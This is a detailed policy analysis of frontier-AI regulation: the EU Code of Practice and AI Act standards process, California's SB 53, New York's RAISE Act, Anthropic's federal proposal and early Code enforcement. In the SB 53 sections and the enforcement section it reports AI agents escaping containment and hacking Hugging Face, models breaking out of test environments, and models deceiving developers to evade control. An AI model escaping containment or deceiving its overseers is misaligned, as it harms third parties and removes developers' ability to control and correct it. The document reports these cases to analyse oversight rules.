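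Under the exemption, the company also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after launch to study the risk, and it may not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the six-monthly updates also stop. If the reference model loses its status, perhaps after a serious incident, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

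Some exemption is reasonable because companies release many small, cheap versions of their models, and testing each one from scratch would waste the time of scarce experts. A more capable flagship model shouldn't qualify if the benchmarks measure capability well. The danger is exempting a model that looks ordinary on quick question sets but is much better at long tasks, which an external evaluator might have discovered.

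### What the company still decides

The drafters fixed most of the steps and records and left most of the important quantities to the companies.

| Matter | The Code fixes | The company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four named risks and a structured search for others | Which other risks are systemic |
| Tests | State-of-the-art methods and some open-ended testing | Which tests to run, and how many |
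| Testing time | Enough for competent work | The length, with 20 business days as a guide |
| Risk tiers | Measurable levels, with at least one not yet reached | Where each tier begins |
| Safety margin | The uncertainties it must cover | Its size |
| Release | No release if the risk is unacceptable | How much risk is acceptable |
| External evaluation | The duty and its exemptions | The evaluators, and at first whether an exemption applies |
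| Reporting | Contents, samples and deadlines | Whether to express risk in numbers or words |

An official can check most of the fixed requirements by reading the documents, such as whether a report has five samples. To challenge a company's own decisions, the AI Office has to show that a test was not state of the art or that a margin was not appropriate.

EU law also limits how much testing the AI Office can demand. Under the principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable for its aim and no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and its burdens must not clearly outweigh its benefits. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) write in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that there is no settled method for applying this principle to AI evaluations. Several of them work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

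They propose judging an evaluation by whether it is realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. They then compare three tests of a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model the sections of code that contain planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is probably not dangerous in this respect, but success proves little. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work but takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most.

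Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator might ask for the cheapest test first and require the others only if there are signs of higher risk. Weak models would then not need the more expensive tests, but the approach depends on good elicitation, as does Anthropic's idea of using simple question sets as a first filter. The regulator would also have to decide how much extra information justifies the extra cost. The researchers found no single measure for this and concluded that it requires a partly normative judgement. A company could therefore cite proportionality to defend itself in a dispute over whether a cheap test was enough.

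## The European standards bodies, 2021–2026

Under the AI Act, companies can rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears. CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards organisations, set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission has asked it only for standards on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. By October 2026, about 18 months after the original deadline for all these standards, one had legal effect. The Code will probably remain in use for years.

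### From request to Official Journal

The Commission's request sets out the subjects, the legal requirements and a deadline. When JTC 21's working groups finish a draft, the national bodies open it to comments from anyone interested, a stage called the public enquiry. The members of CEN and CENELEC then hold a formal vote. The approved text becomes a European standard that companies can buy, but it has no special legal effect yet.

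The Commission assesses each standard before it can give companies a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that its staff would use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The standard's text must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible, so that an inspector can verify compliance objectively. Requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. If the standard passes, the Commission lists it in the Official Journal and the presumption begins. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to the Act, so a company can see which duties the presumption covers.

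The checklist can't apply literally to every standard, since a quality-management system is mostly about how a company organises its work. But parts of the Code, such as its guidance on evaluators' qualifications and its unspecified safety margins, would have difficulty passing it. A standard for general-purpose models would probably have to be more exact than the Code.

After a standard is listed, a member state or the European Parliament can still formally object that the standard falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep the listing, restrict it or withdraw it.

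### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission first requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and replaced that request in June 2025 to match the final text. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking that a system meets the law).

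*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, confirms that the request excludes the duties for general-purpose models. According to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the Commission had still not requested standards for these models by October 2026 and was directing companies to the Code instead.

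JTC 21 can't be working on a harmonised standard for these models without a request, though it could draft a voluntary one that gives no presumption of conformity. The first AI standard took 41 months from request to listing. At that pace, a standard requested in January 2027 would be listed in June 2030.

The JRC researchers expect the current standards to work for any high-risk system that contains a general-purpose model. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on a language model would have to test how well the whole tool handles applications, but not whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

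The request also defines "state of the art" very differently from the Code. In the request, the term means a developed stage of technology, based on consolidated findings and "accepted as good practice", and it need not include the latest experimental research. This is close to what the Code calls best practice.

A company that signed the Code should therefore switch to a better test once other teams have reproduced its results, but a standards committee could reasonably wait until the industry accepts the test. Some caution makes sense in a text that creates a legal presumption, because a promising test may turn out to be unreliable. But if the Commission used the same definition in a request for general-purpose models, the resulting standard could require less of evaluations than the Code does now.

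### Why international standards were not enough

European standards bodies usually adopt international standards where they can. The two main international organisations, ISO and IEC, already had several on AI. The JRC researchers found that these tended to focus on risks to the organisation that uses AI, while the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Whether a company assesses risk to itself or to the people affected can change what it does. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 200 qualified applicants with disabilities every year. The company expects one lawsuit every two years, costing €50,000. As a risk to the organisation, the fault costs €25,000 a year, and a €100,000 repair would take four years to pay for itself. Under the AI Act, the company must consider the harm to all 200 applicants, whether or not they sue.

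The researchers also found that international standards often describe how an organisation should work rather than what its product must achieve. Some contain only recommendations, which can't support a presumption of conformity because they don't require anything. The existing standards also didn't cover many modern systems, including those based on generative AI.

The European Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation and an obvious candidate for the Act's quality-management duties. It found "foundational differences" from the Act in the standard's concept of risk and overall objective. A company certified under the standard may have useful procedures, but it can't use the certificate to claim the presumption of conformity.

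The researchers thought drafters could use parts of ISO/IEC 42001, existing security controls, ISO's general methods for conformity assessment and a planned international standard on transparency. They also suggested European product-safety standards as a reference for risk and quality management. None of these is a framework that an AI company wrote for its most advanced models. Company practice reaches the standards mainly through the industry experts who help write them.

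### What the standards ask of testing

The quality-management standard, EN 18286, is the furthest along. It covers the procedures and records a provider needs to keep its work in line with the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Its main legal basis is Article 17, whose requirements include written procedures for testing a system before, during and after development, and a set frequency for the tests. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* calls the draft "home-grown", meaning that JTC 21 wrote it for the AI Act rather than adopting it from ISO.

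A quality-management system can show that a company tests on schedule and keeps proper records, but not that the tests are any good. A company could follow its procedures perfectly while testing a recruitment tool on data that includes no older applicants. Following EN 18286 gives a provider a presumption of conformity with the quality-management duties it covers, but the provider must still prove in some other way that its AI system is accurate.

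The draft European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, deals more directly with testing. CEN-CENELEC sent the draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), to its national members for enquiry in May 2026. The Commission asked for it to cover all of Article 9, which requires providers to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The Commission's request defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and treats risk management as a process that continues throughout a system's life.

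The JRC researchers wanted providers to prove through testing that their safeguards work. They thought the standards should set clear criteria for how a provider chooses and justifies its safeguards and pass marks. They did not expect the standards to prescribe these for every system, since high-risk systems range from medical devices to border control.

The request is more specific about accuracy, which it defines as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for. It warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy. If only 5% of applicants are suitable for a job, a tool that rejects everyone is right 95% of the time but finds none of the suitable applicants.

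A provider might decide that its tool must accept 90% of suitable applicants, with a gap of no more than three percentage points between men and women. To measure the gap to within three points, it would need test data on about 770 suitable applicants of each sex. A good standard would include a method for calculating the required sample size, so that an inspector could check the provider's figure.

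Comparable rules for dangerous abilities are much harder to write. The provider of a recruitment tool can compare thousands of its decisions with those of experienced recruiters, while testers of dangerous abilities have almost no real cases to go by. JTC 21's work on high-risk systems would therefore be only a limited guide to a standard for Article 55.

### Who sits on the committee

National standards bodies appoint the experts on JTC 21, but nobody publishes a list of their employers. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics on the interests the experts represent. The committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

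The Commission's only figure comes from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. The Commission said that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It did not give the exact shares or the response rate. The results are on the internal platform, so outsiders can't check them.

Corporate Europe Observatory, whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, says that a few large companies dominate the work. Its claim and the Commission's figure could both be correct, because a large company can pay staff to attend every meeting for years, while an academic may manage only a few. The independents may also include consultants with corporate clients. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to disclose whom they represent.

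More is known about the public bodies and interest groups. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers when the Commission replied, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. Four EU-funded organisations also follow the work on behalf of small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. Small Business Standards chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in every working group. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), they contributed to the quality-management standard from the beginning.

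These groups therefore had better access to the drafting than civil society had to the provider workshops for the Code. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) €366,000 for all their standards work, not only AI. Such organisations still report that long procedures and the cost of taking part make it difficult to contribute.

The Commission defends industry's central role by arguing that the work requires technical expertise and that companies are the main users of standards. Those are good reasons to include companies, but they don't justify keeping the companies' names from the public.

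### The court rulings and the Ombudsman's inquiry

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *James Elliott Construction* in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private bodies write them. The Court can therefore interpret these standards. It also stressed the Commission's duty to monitor the drafting in detail and check the final text.

Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024, the Court held in *Public.Resource.Org* that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because people must be able to read the law that affects them.

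A further question is whether the public can see how the experts drafted the AI standards. The European Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is listed, so the ruling doesn't apply to drafts, agendas or minutes. It also says it must refuse requests for preparatory documents because releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process.

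Anjinho had opened her inquiry in September 2025. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* summarises Corporate Europe Observatory's complaints that the standards bodies did not have to disclose who was working on the standards, did not publish minutes, and did not represent different interests fairly. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which publish their members' names and require members to declare conflicts of interest.

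The Commission replied that such rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems, because their employees could not declare themselves free of conflicts. This is a reasonable objection to the conflict rule, but publishing people's employers would not exclude anyone. The Commission's only response on disclosure was that it would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. The two bodies' members sell standards, and a list of names seems unlikely to reduce those sales.

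Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's case record (2026). Two days later, the European Ombudsman announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that she had asked the Commission for improvements. Her requests are not binding, but the Commission writes the standardisation requests and funds some of the work, so it could try to make more disclosure a condition of both.

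The Commission listed EN 18286, the finished quality-management standard, in October 2026. The listing made it part of EU law, so the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment should entitle anyone to ask the Commission for a copy. By then it is too late to influence the text. Outsiders can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) refers readers who want details of unfinished standards to their national bodies because the projects are confidential.

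### Missed deadlines and emergency measures

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver the standards by April 2025. In September 2024 they warned the Commission of significant delays. The JRC researchers attributed the slow progress partly to disagreements over which new standards to write and what each should cover.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the Commission and the JRC reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. In June the Commission issued a new request with a deadline of 31 August, less than ten weeks later, and the standards bodies missed that too.

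In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted two exceptional measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. The standards bodies could also publish a draft without a formal vote if it passed the public enquiry. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

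The law firm CMS reports that critics thought the smaller group and shortened procedure weakened the principle of consensus. Some drafters within CEN-CENELEC argued that the changes were likely to seriously harm standardisation. The boards answered that the working groups would still see each draft and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

Their answer doesn't fully deal with what happens to the comments. When the standards bodies skip the vote, they address comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. Suppose a hospital points out that a proposed test misses a dangerous fault in diagnostic software. The bodies could publish the test unchanged and promise to correct it later. The Commission should catch a serious mistake when it assesses the standard, but if it doesn't, companies that use the faulty test will be presumed to comply with the rules until the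 test is corrected.

EN 18286 went through a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The option to skip that vote matters more for the drafts that reached the enquiry later.

Legislators postponed the duties for standalone high-risk systems until December 2027. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The duties had been due to start six days later.

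Without standards, every provider would have had to work out for itself what the law required, which would have been hardest for small firms. But the postponement leaves job applicants and borrowers without the Act's high-risk protections for another 16 months. It also shows that a late standard can delay the law, so a company that dislikes the law has less reason to hurry the drafting. Nothing suggests that any company on JTC 21 deliberately slowed the work.

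The Commission could have reduced its dependence on the committee by writing common specifications, the official substitute for late standards. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so for the time being, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### Where each standard stands

| Area | Standard | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Listed in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
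| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent to public enquiry, May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Sent to public enquiry, 7 May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Under development, October 2026 |
| Datasets, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and conformity assessment | Several drafts | Under development, October 2026 |

The listing of EN 18286 took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Marcelin says all the other requested standards were still under development that month.

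Of JTC 21's standards, only EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, counts 18 published standards and 35 in development, but these totals include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

The remaining standards could still arrive before the duties begin. The quality-management draft entered enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, and reached the Official Journal just under a year later. At the same pace, the Commission would list the cybersecurity standard in late April 2027, about seven months before the first high-risk duties apply. The listing could come a little earlier, since CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027.

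The Commission's 2025 request expires on 28 February 2027, which leaves little room for further delay unless the Commission extends it. Providers will need time to change their products once they can read the final standards. Seven months may be enough to revise some documents, but not to collect new training data and repeat a medical trial.

### A standard compared with the Code

| | Harmonised AI standard | The Code |
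|---|---|---|
| Speed | 41 months from the first request to the first listing | Just over nine months from the opening to the final text |
| Authors | Experts appointed by national bodies, with no public list of employers | Thirteen experts chosen by the AI Office, with no financial interests at stake |
| Openness during drafting | One public enquiry, with confidential minutes and working drafts | Three public drafts, with closed workshops for providers |
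| Access to the final text | On sale, and open to access requests once listed | Free online |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity | Evidence of compliance |
| Revision | New draft, enquiry and assessment | New round of drafting and assessment, with a review expected at least every two years |

The Code's drafters worked faster partly because they could leave many of the numbers to companies, while a standards committee is supposed to leave no room for arbitrary choices. JTC 21 also started before legislators had settled the text of the Act. The 41 months show how long it can take to agree on precise rules, even for a subject as familiar as quality management, but given these differences, they don't prove that standards bodies are inefficient.

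In some respects, the standards process gives companies fewer privileges than the Code process did. Companies had their own workshops on the Code, whereas consumer groups and trade unions can join them in the JTC 21 working groups, and national bodies hold the final vote. But outsiders find it harder to tell who influenced a standard than who influenced the Code, for which Corporate Europe Observatory could at least count the companies invited to the workshops.

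A weak test would also do more damage in a standard, because companies that used it would be presumed to comply. To replace it, the standards bodies and the Commission would have to repeat most of the procedure. It is therefore sensible to wait for better evidence before turning the Code's evaluation methods into a standard, even though this leaves companies with less legal certainty.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed changing the rules for all European standards. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four, set clearer deadlines and clarify when it can use common specifications. It also wants to allow wider use of technical specifications written outside the official standards bodies, under defined conditions. If legislators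 agree, an industry group could have a quicker way to bring its own testing protocol into EU law. The conditions would have to ensure that people outside the industry had checked whether the protocol works.

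## American state laws that bind companies to their own frameworks, 2025–2026

California and New York use a simpler legal technique than the EU. Each state requires large AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but mostly lets them choose the tests, thresholds and safeguards. The state can sue a developer that doesn't follow its framework. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American state law specifically about the safety of the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

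In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down quickly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 took its place a year later.

### What a framework must cover

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million the previous year. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained such a model would have to publish basic information about it and report serious incidents, but wouldn't need a framework.

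The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The list does not include large-scale manipulation, one of the Code's four named risks.

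A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including setting and testing capability thresholds, choosing safeguards, deciding on release, using outside assessors, securing model weights and managing the risks of models that only its own staff use. Most of these subjects already appeared in the first three company frameworks.

The first subject on the list is how the company incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The company must explain its approach, but the law doesn't name any standard it must adopt. A company could probably comply by writing that it had considered an international standard and found it unsuitable. But if it writes that it follows the standard, it must do so, because the law also requires it to comply with its own framework. The Code is more demanding because signatories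 must use evaluation methods that are at least state of the art.

When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes.

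### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

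In the first prominent case, OpenAI's agents broke out of their containment in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is a serious gap because an escape that injures nobody gives a regulator the early warning it needs.

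SB 53 forbids companies to punish employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this limit to late amendments. A programmer on another team who came across a hidden test result might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect an employee who reported a suspected breach of SB 53. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

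Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A large developer can be liable for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement about its risks, or not following its own framework. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue, while the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% would be $300 million. The state penalty alone wouldn't deter a large AI company, but a court judgment would also hurt its reputation.

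### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before and after she signed the bill in December 2025, and on 27 March 2026 signed an amended version that closely follows SB 53. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two laws.

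New York's amended RAISE Act now defines a large developer by revenue instead of computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The final text does not require outside audits or protect whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

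New York's most useful addition may be a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office will administer the act and enforce parts of it alongside the attorney general. Large developers will fund it. Its staff could learn to read technical frameworks critically, which is hard for a general prosecutor. The office has no record yet because the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since become the third state with a law of this kind.

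President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI in December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Moses describes a Justice Department task force that targets California's laws, among others. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one.

A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, the two members who wrote it joined colleagues in backing the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national rules on frameworks, incident reports and independent audits to avoid a "patchwork of state regulations" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the AI bills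 that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). As of early December 2026, SB 53 remains in force, and New York's law is due to take effect on schedule.

### When a company weakens its own threshold

Suppose a company promises in its framework to apply extra safeguards to any model that raises novices' average score on a virus-planning exercise by at least one point out of ten. Its new model raises the score by 1.5 points. On 1 June the company changes the threshold to two points, and the next day it releases the model without the extra safeguards.

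| | California's SB 53 | The EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the change | Publish the new framework and a justification by 1 July | Send the new framework, with a changelog, to the AI Office by 8 June |
| Report on the model | Public summary of the risk assessment on release | Detailed report to the AI Office on release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| Standard for the new threshold | None | Must be appropriate and leave the risk acceptable, by criteria the company justifies |
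| Powers over the model | None under SB 53 | Demand information, test the model, require safeguards, restrict or withdraw it |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Neither system requires the company to get approval or wait before it releases the model. In California, the public could read about the model's risks on 2 June but not learn until a month later that the company had changed the threshold. The law is unclear on whether the old framework binds the company until it publishes the new one. The attorney general could argue that it does, since otherwise a company could excuse almost any breach by claiming it had changed its policy the day before.

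If the company publishes on time and gives its true reasons, the attorney general has little basis for a case, because the law requires a justification but doesn't require it to be a good one. The company might only need to say "We now consider the earlier threshold too cautious," provided it believes that.

The AI Office could challenge the decision itself. It could ask the company why a 1.5-point gain was dangerous in May and acceptable in June, and run its own tests if the answer was poor. To impose a fine, it would still have to establish a breach of the AI Act, and the company would defend its threshold as appropriate. But the dispute would at least be about whether the model was safe, whereas in California it would mostly be about dates and the company's honesty.

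### Flexible rules and modest promises

The main argument for California's approach is that nobody yet knows which methods should be compulsory. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes a dilemma in which acting too early could entrench ineffective policies and acting too late could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for better rules later. AEI also argues for starting with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules.

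The law does avoid ossification, in which rules keep requiring a method after it has stopped working. If researchers discover in March that a biology test misses dangerous models, a company in California can replace it in April without waiting for a committee. A company bound by a detailed standard might have to keep running the old test for years.

Another advantage of SB 53 is that anyone can read the framework, apart from redactions, and compare it with last year's version or a competitor's, whereas under the Code the public often gets only a summary. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its published framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber abilities high but had not applied the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the group thought the framework required. Fortune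 reported that OpenAI denied any violation, saying that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous.

Whoever was right, the dispute would hardly have mattered legally a year earlier. It also shows the weakness of binding companies to their own frameworks, because the company's defence benefits from the ambiguity of a sentence it wrote itself.

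A company can also reduce its liability by promising less. If one developer promises to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, another promises to test "as appropriate", and both skip a test, only the first has clearly broken its framework. The law therefore gives companies a reason to be vague and exposes the most careful company to the most legal risk.

Under SB 53, the attorney general could hold Anthropic to the firm commitments in its current policy, but probably not to the stricter steps that it only recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also had competitive reasons to separate the two, so the law may not be why it did so. But the policy shows that a company can make a demanding promise unenforceable by turning it into a recommendation.

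Advocacy groups, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature's analysis. But *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened its safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. Moses points out that no California law sets a substantive standard that a model must meet before release.

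SB 53 works best as a way to collect information, and even for that it needs a broader definition of incidents. Singer and colleagues, who support the approach, want California to collect more information on serious incidents and build its capacity for evaluation. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification and broader incident reporting. California's attorney general and a state senator have since introduced a bill with "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

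### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now argues that self-written rules are not enough. On 30 November 2026, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined federal legislation for the most advanced models. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training such a model or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test it for risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and the government could block its release or further training. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that companies would also have to give resident evaluators "roughly employee-like access", and that legislators would limit both the use of AI to build better AI and the industry's overall pace.

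Amodei's reason is that one careless company could endanger everyone, even if the others behave well. SB 53 can't prevent this, because a careless company can write a careless framework and follow it fully.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that ends up serving the industry it is meant to control. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raises the suspicion that leading companies want rules to "cement their market position and block new competitors".

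Compulsory testing could favour large companies. If testing a model costs $5 million, that is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million a year but 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. Legislators can reduce this advantage by exempting smaller firms, as California and New York do, or by paying for the tests from a levy based on revenue. This is a good reason to design the rules carefully, but outside testing may still be necessary.

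A better reason for suspicion is the draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress a few weeks earlier. According to Politico's account, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses nearly the same figures to define which risks a company must manage. They would be much harder to meet as a condition for blocking a release, because an official would have to prove in advance that a disaster was imminent.

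Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under existing law. Anthropic said it would revise the bill after the criticism (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei's November outline sets a lower bar for blocking a model, an "unacceptable risk to the public", but doesn't define the term. Legislators would have to define it, and they would do better not to take the definition from a company's framework.

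## Applying and enforcing the Code, August 2025 to December 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, companies signed the Code and began discussing the meaning of its vaguer terms with the AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has sent developers formal questions, including some about models that broke out of their test environments. By early December it had announced no breach findings or fines.

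### Who signed

On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's list included 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The compliance newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) had counted 29 signatories in February. The Commission says new signatures can take time to appear, but that wouldn't make the number fall. Some firms may have withdrawn, or the two counts may follow different rules.

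Many of the smaller signatories probably don't develop models with systemic risk, so the total number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies the Safety and Security chapter applies to. Most of the leading American developers have signed. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, are not listed as signatories.

Meta is the most important American company to have refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the Act. If a particular measure does go beyond the Act, Meta can comply with the law without it, but would still have to show how its own methods satisfy Article 55. When Papadatos compared company frameworks in 2025, Meta's did not cover loss of control, so the AI Office would have good reason to ask how the company deals with that risk.

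xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. So even a company hostile to much of the Code accepted the chapter on dangerous abilities, which fits the impression from the drafting that industry fought hardest over copyright.

### One framework before and after the Code

Google DeepMind's framework is a useful example because the company revised it ten weeks after the final Code appeared. The original version, from May 2024, had no threshold for manipulation and did not cover models that act against their operators. The company began to address deceptive models in a February 2025 update.

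Version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation and more detail on misaligned models, which brought it closer to the four risks named in the Code. The company also extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models, where a model that speeds up AI research could be dangerous before any customer has access to it. The Code likewise covers a model's development, use and release.

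The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Code influenced the new version. Google DeepMind attributed the changes to its own research and its work with outside experts, and it had started on misalignment before the Code was final. The addition of manipulation is better evidence, because providers had asked the chairs to remove that risk from the compulsory list, and Google then signed a Code that included it.

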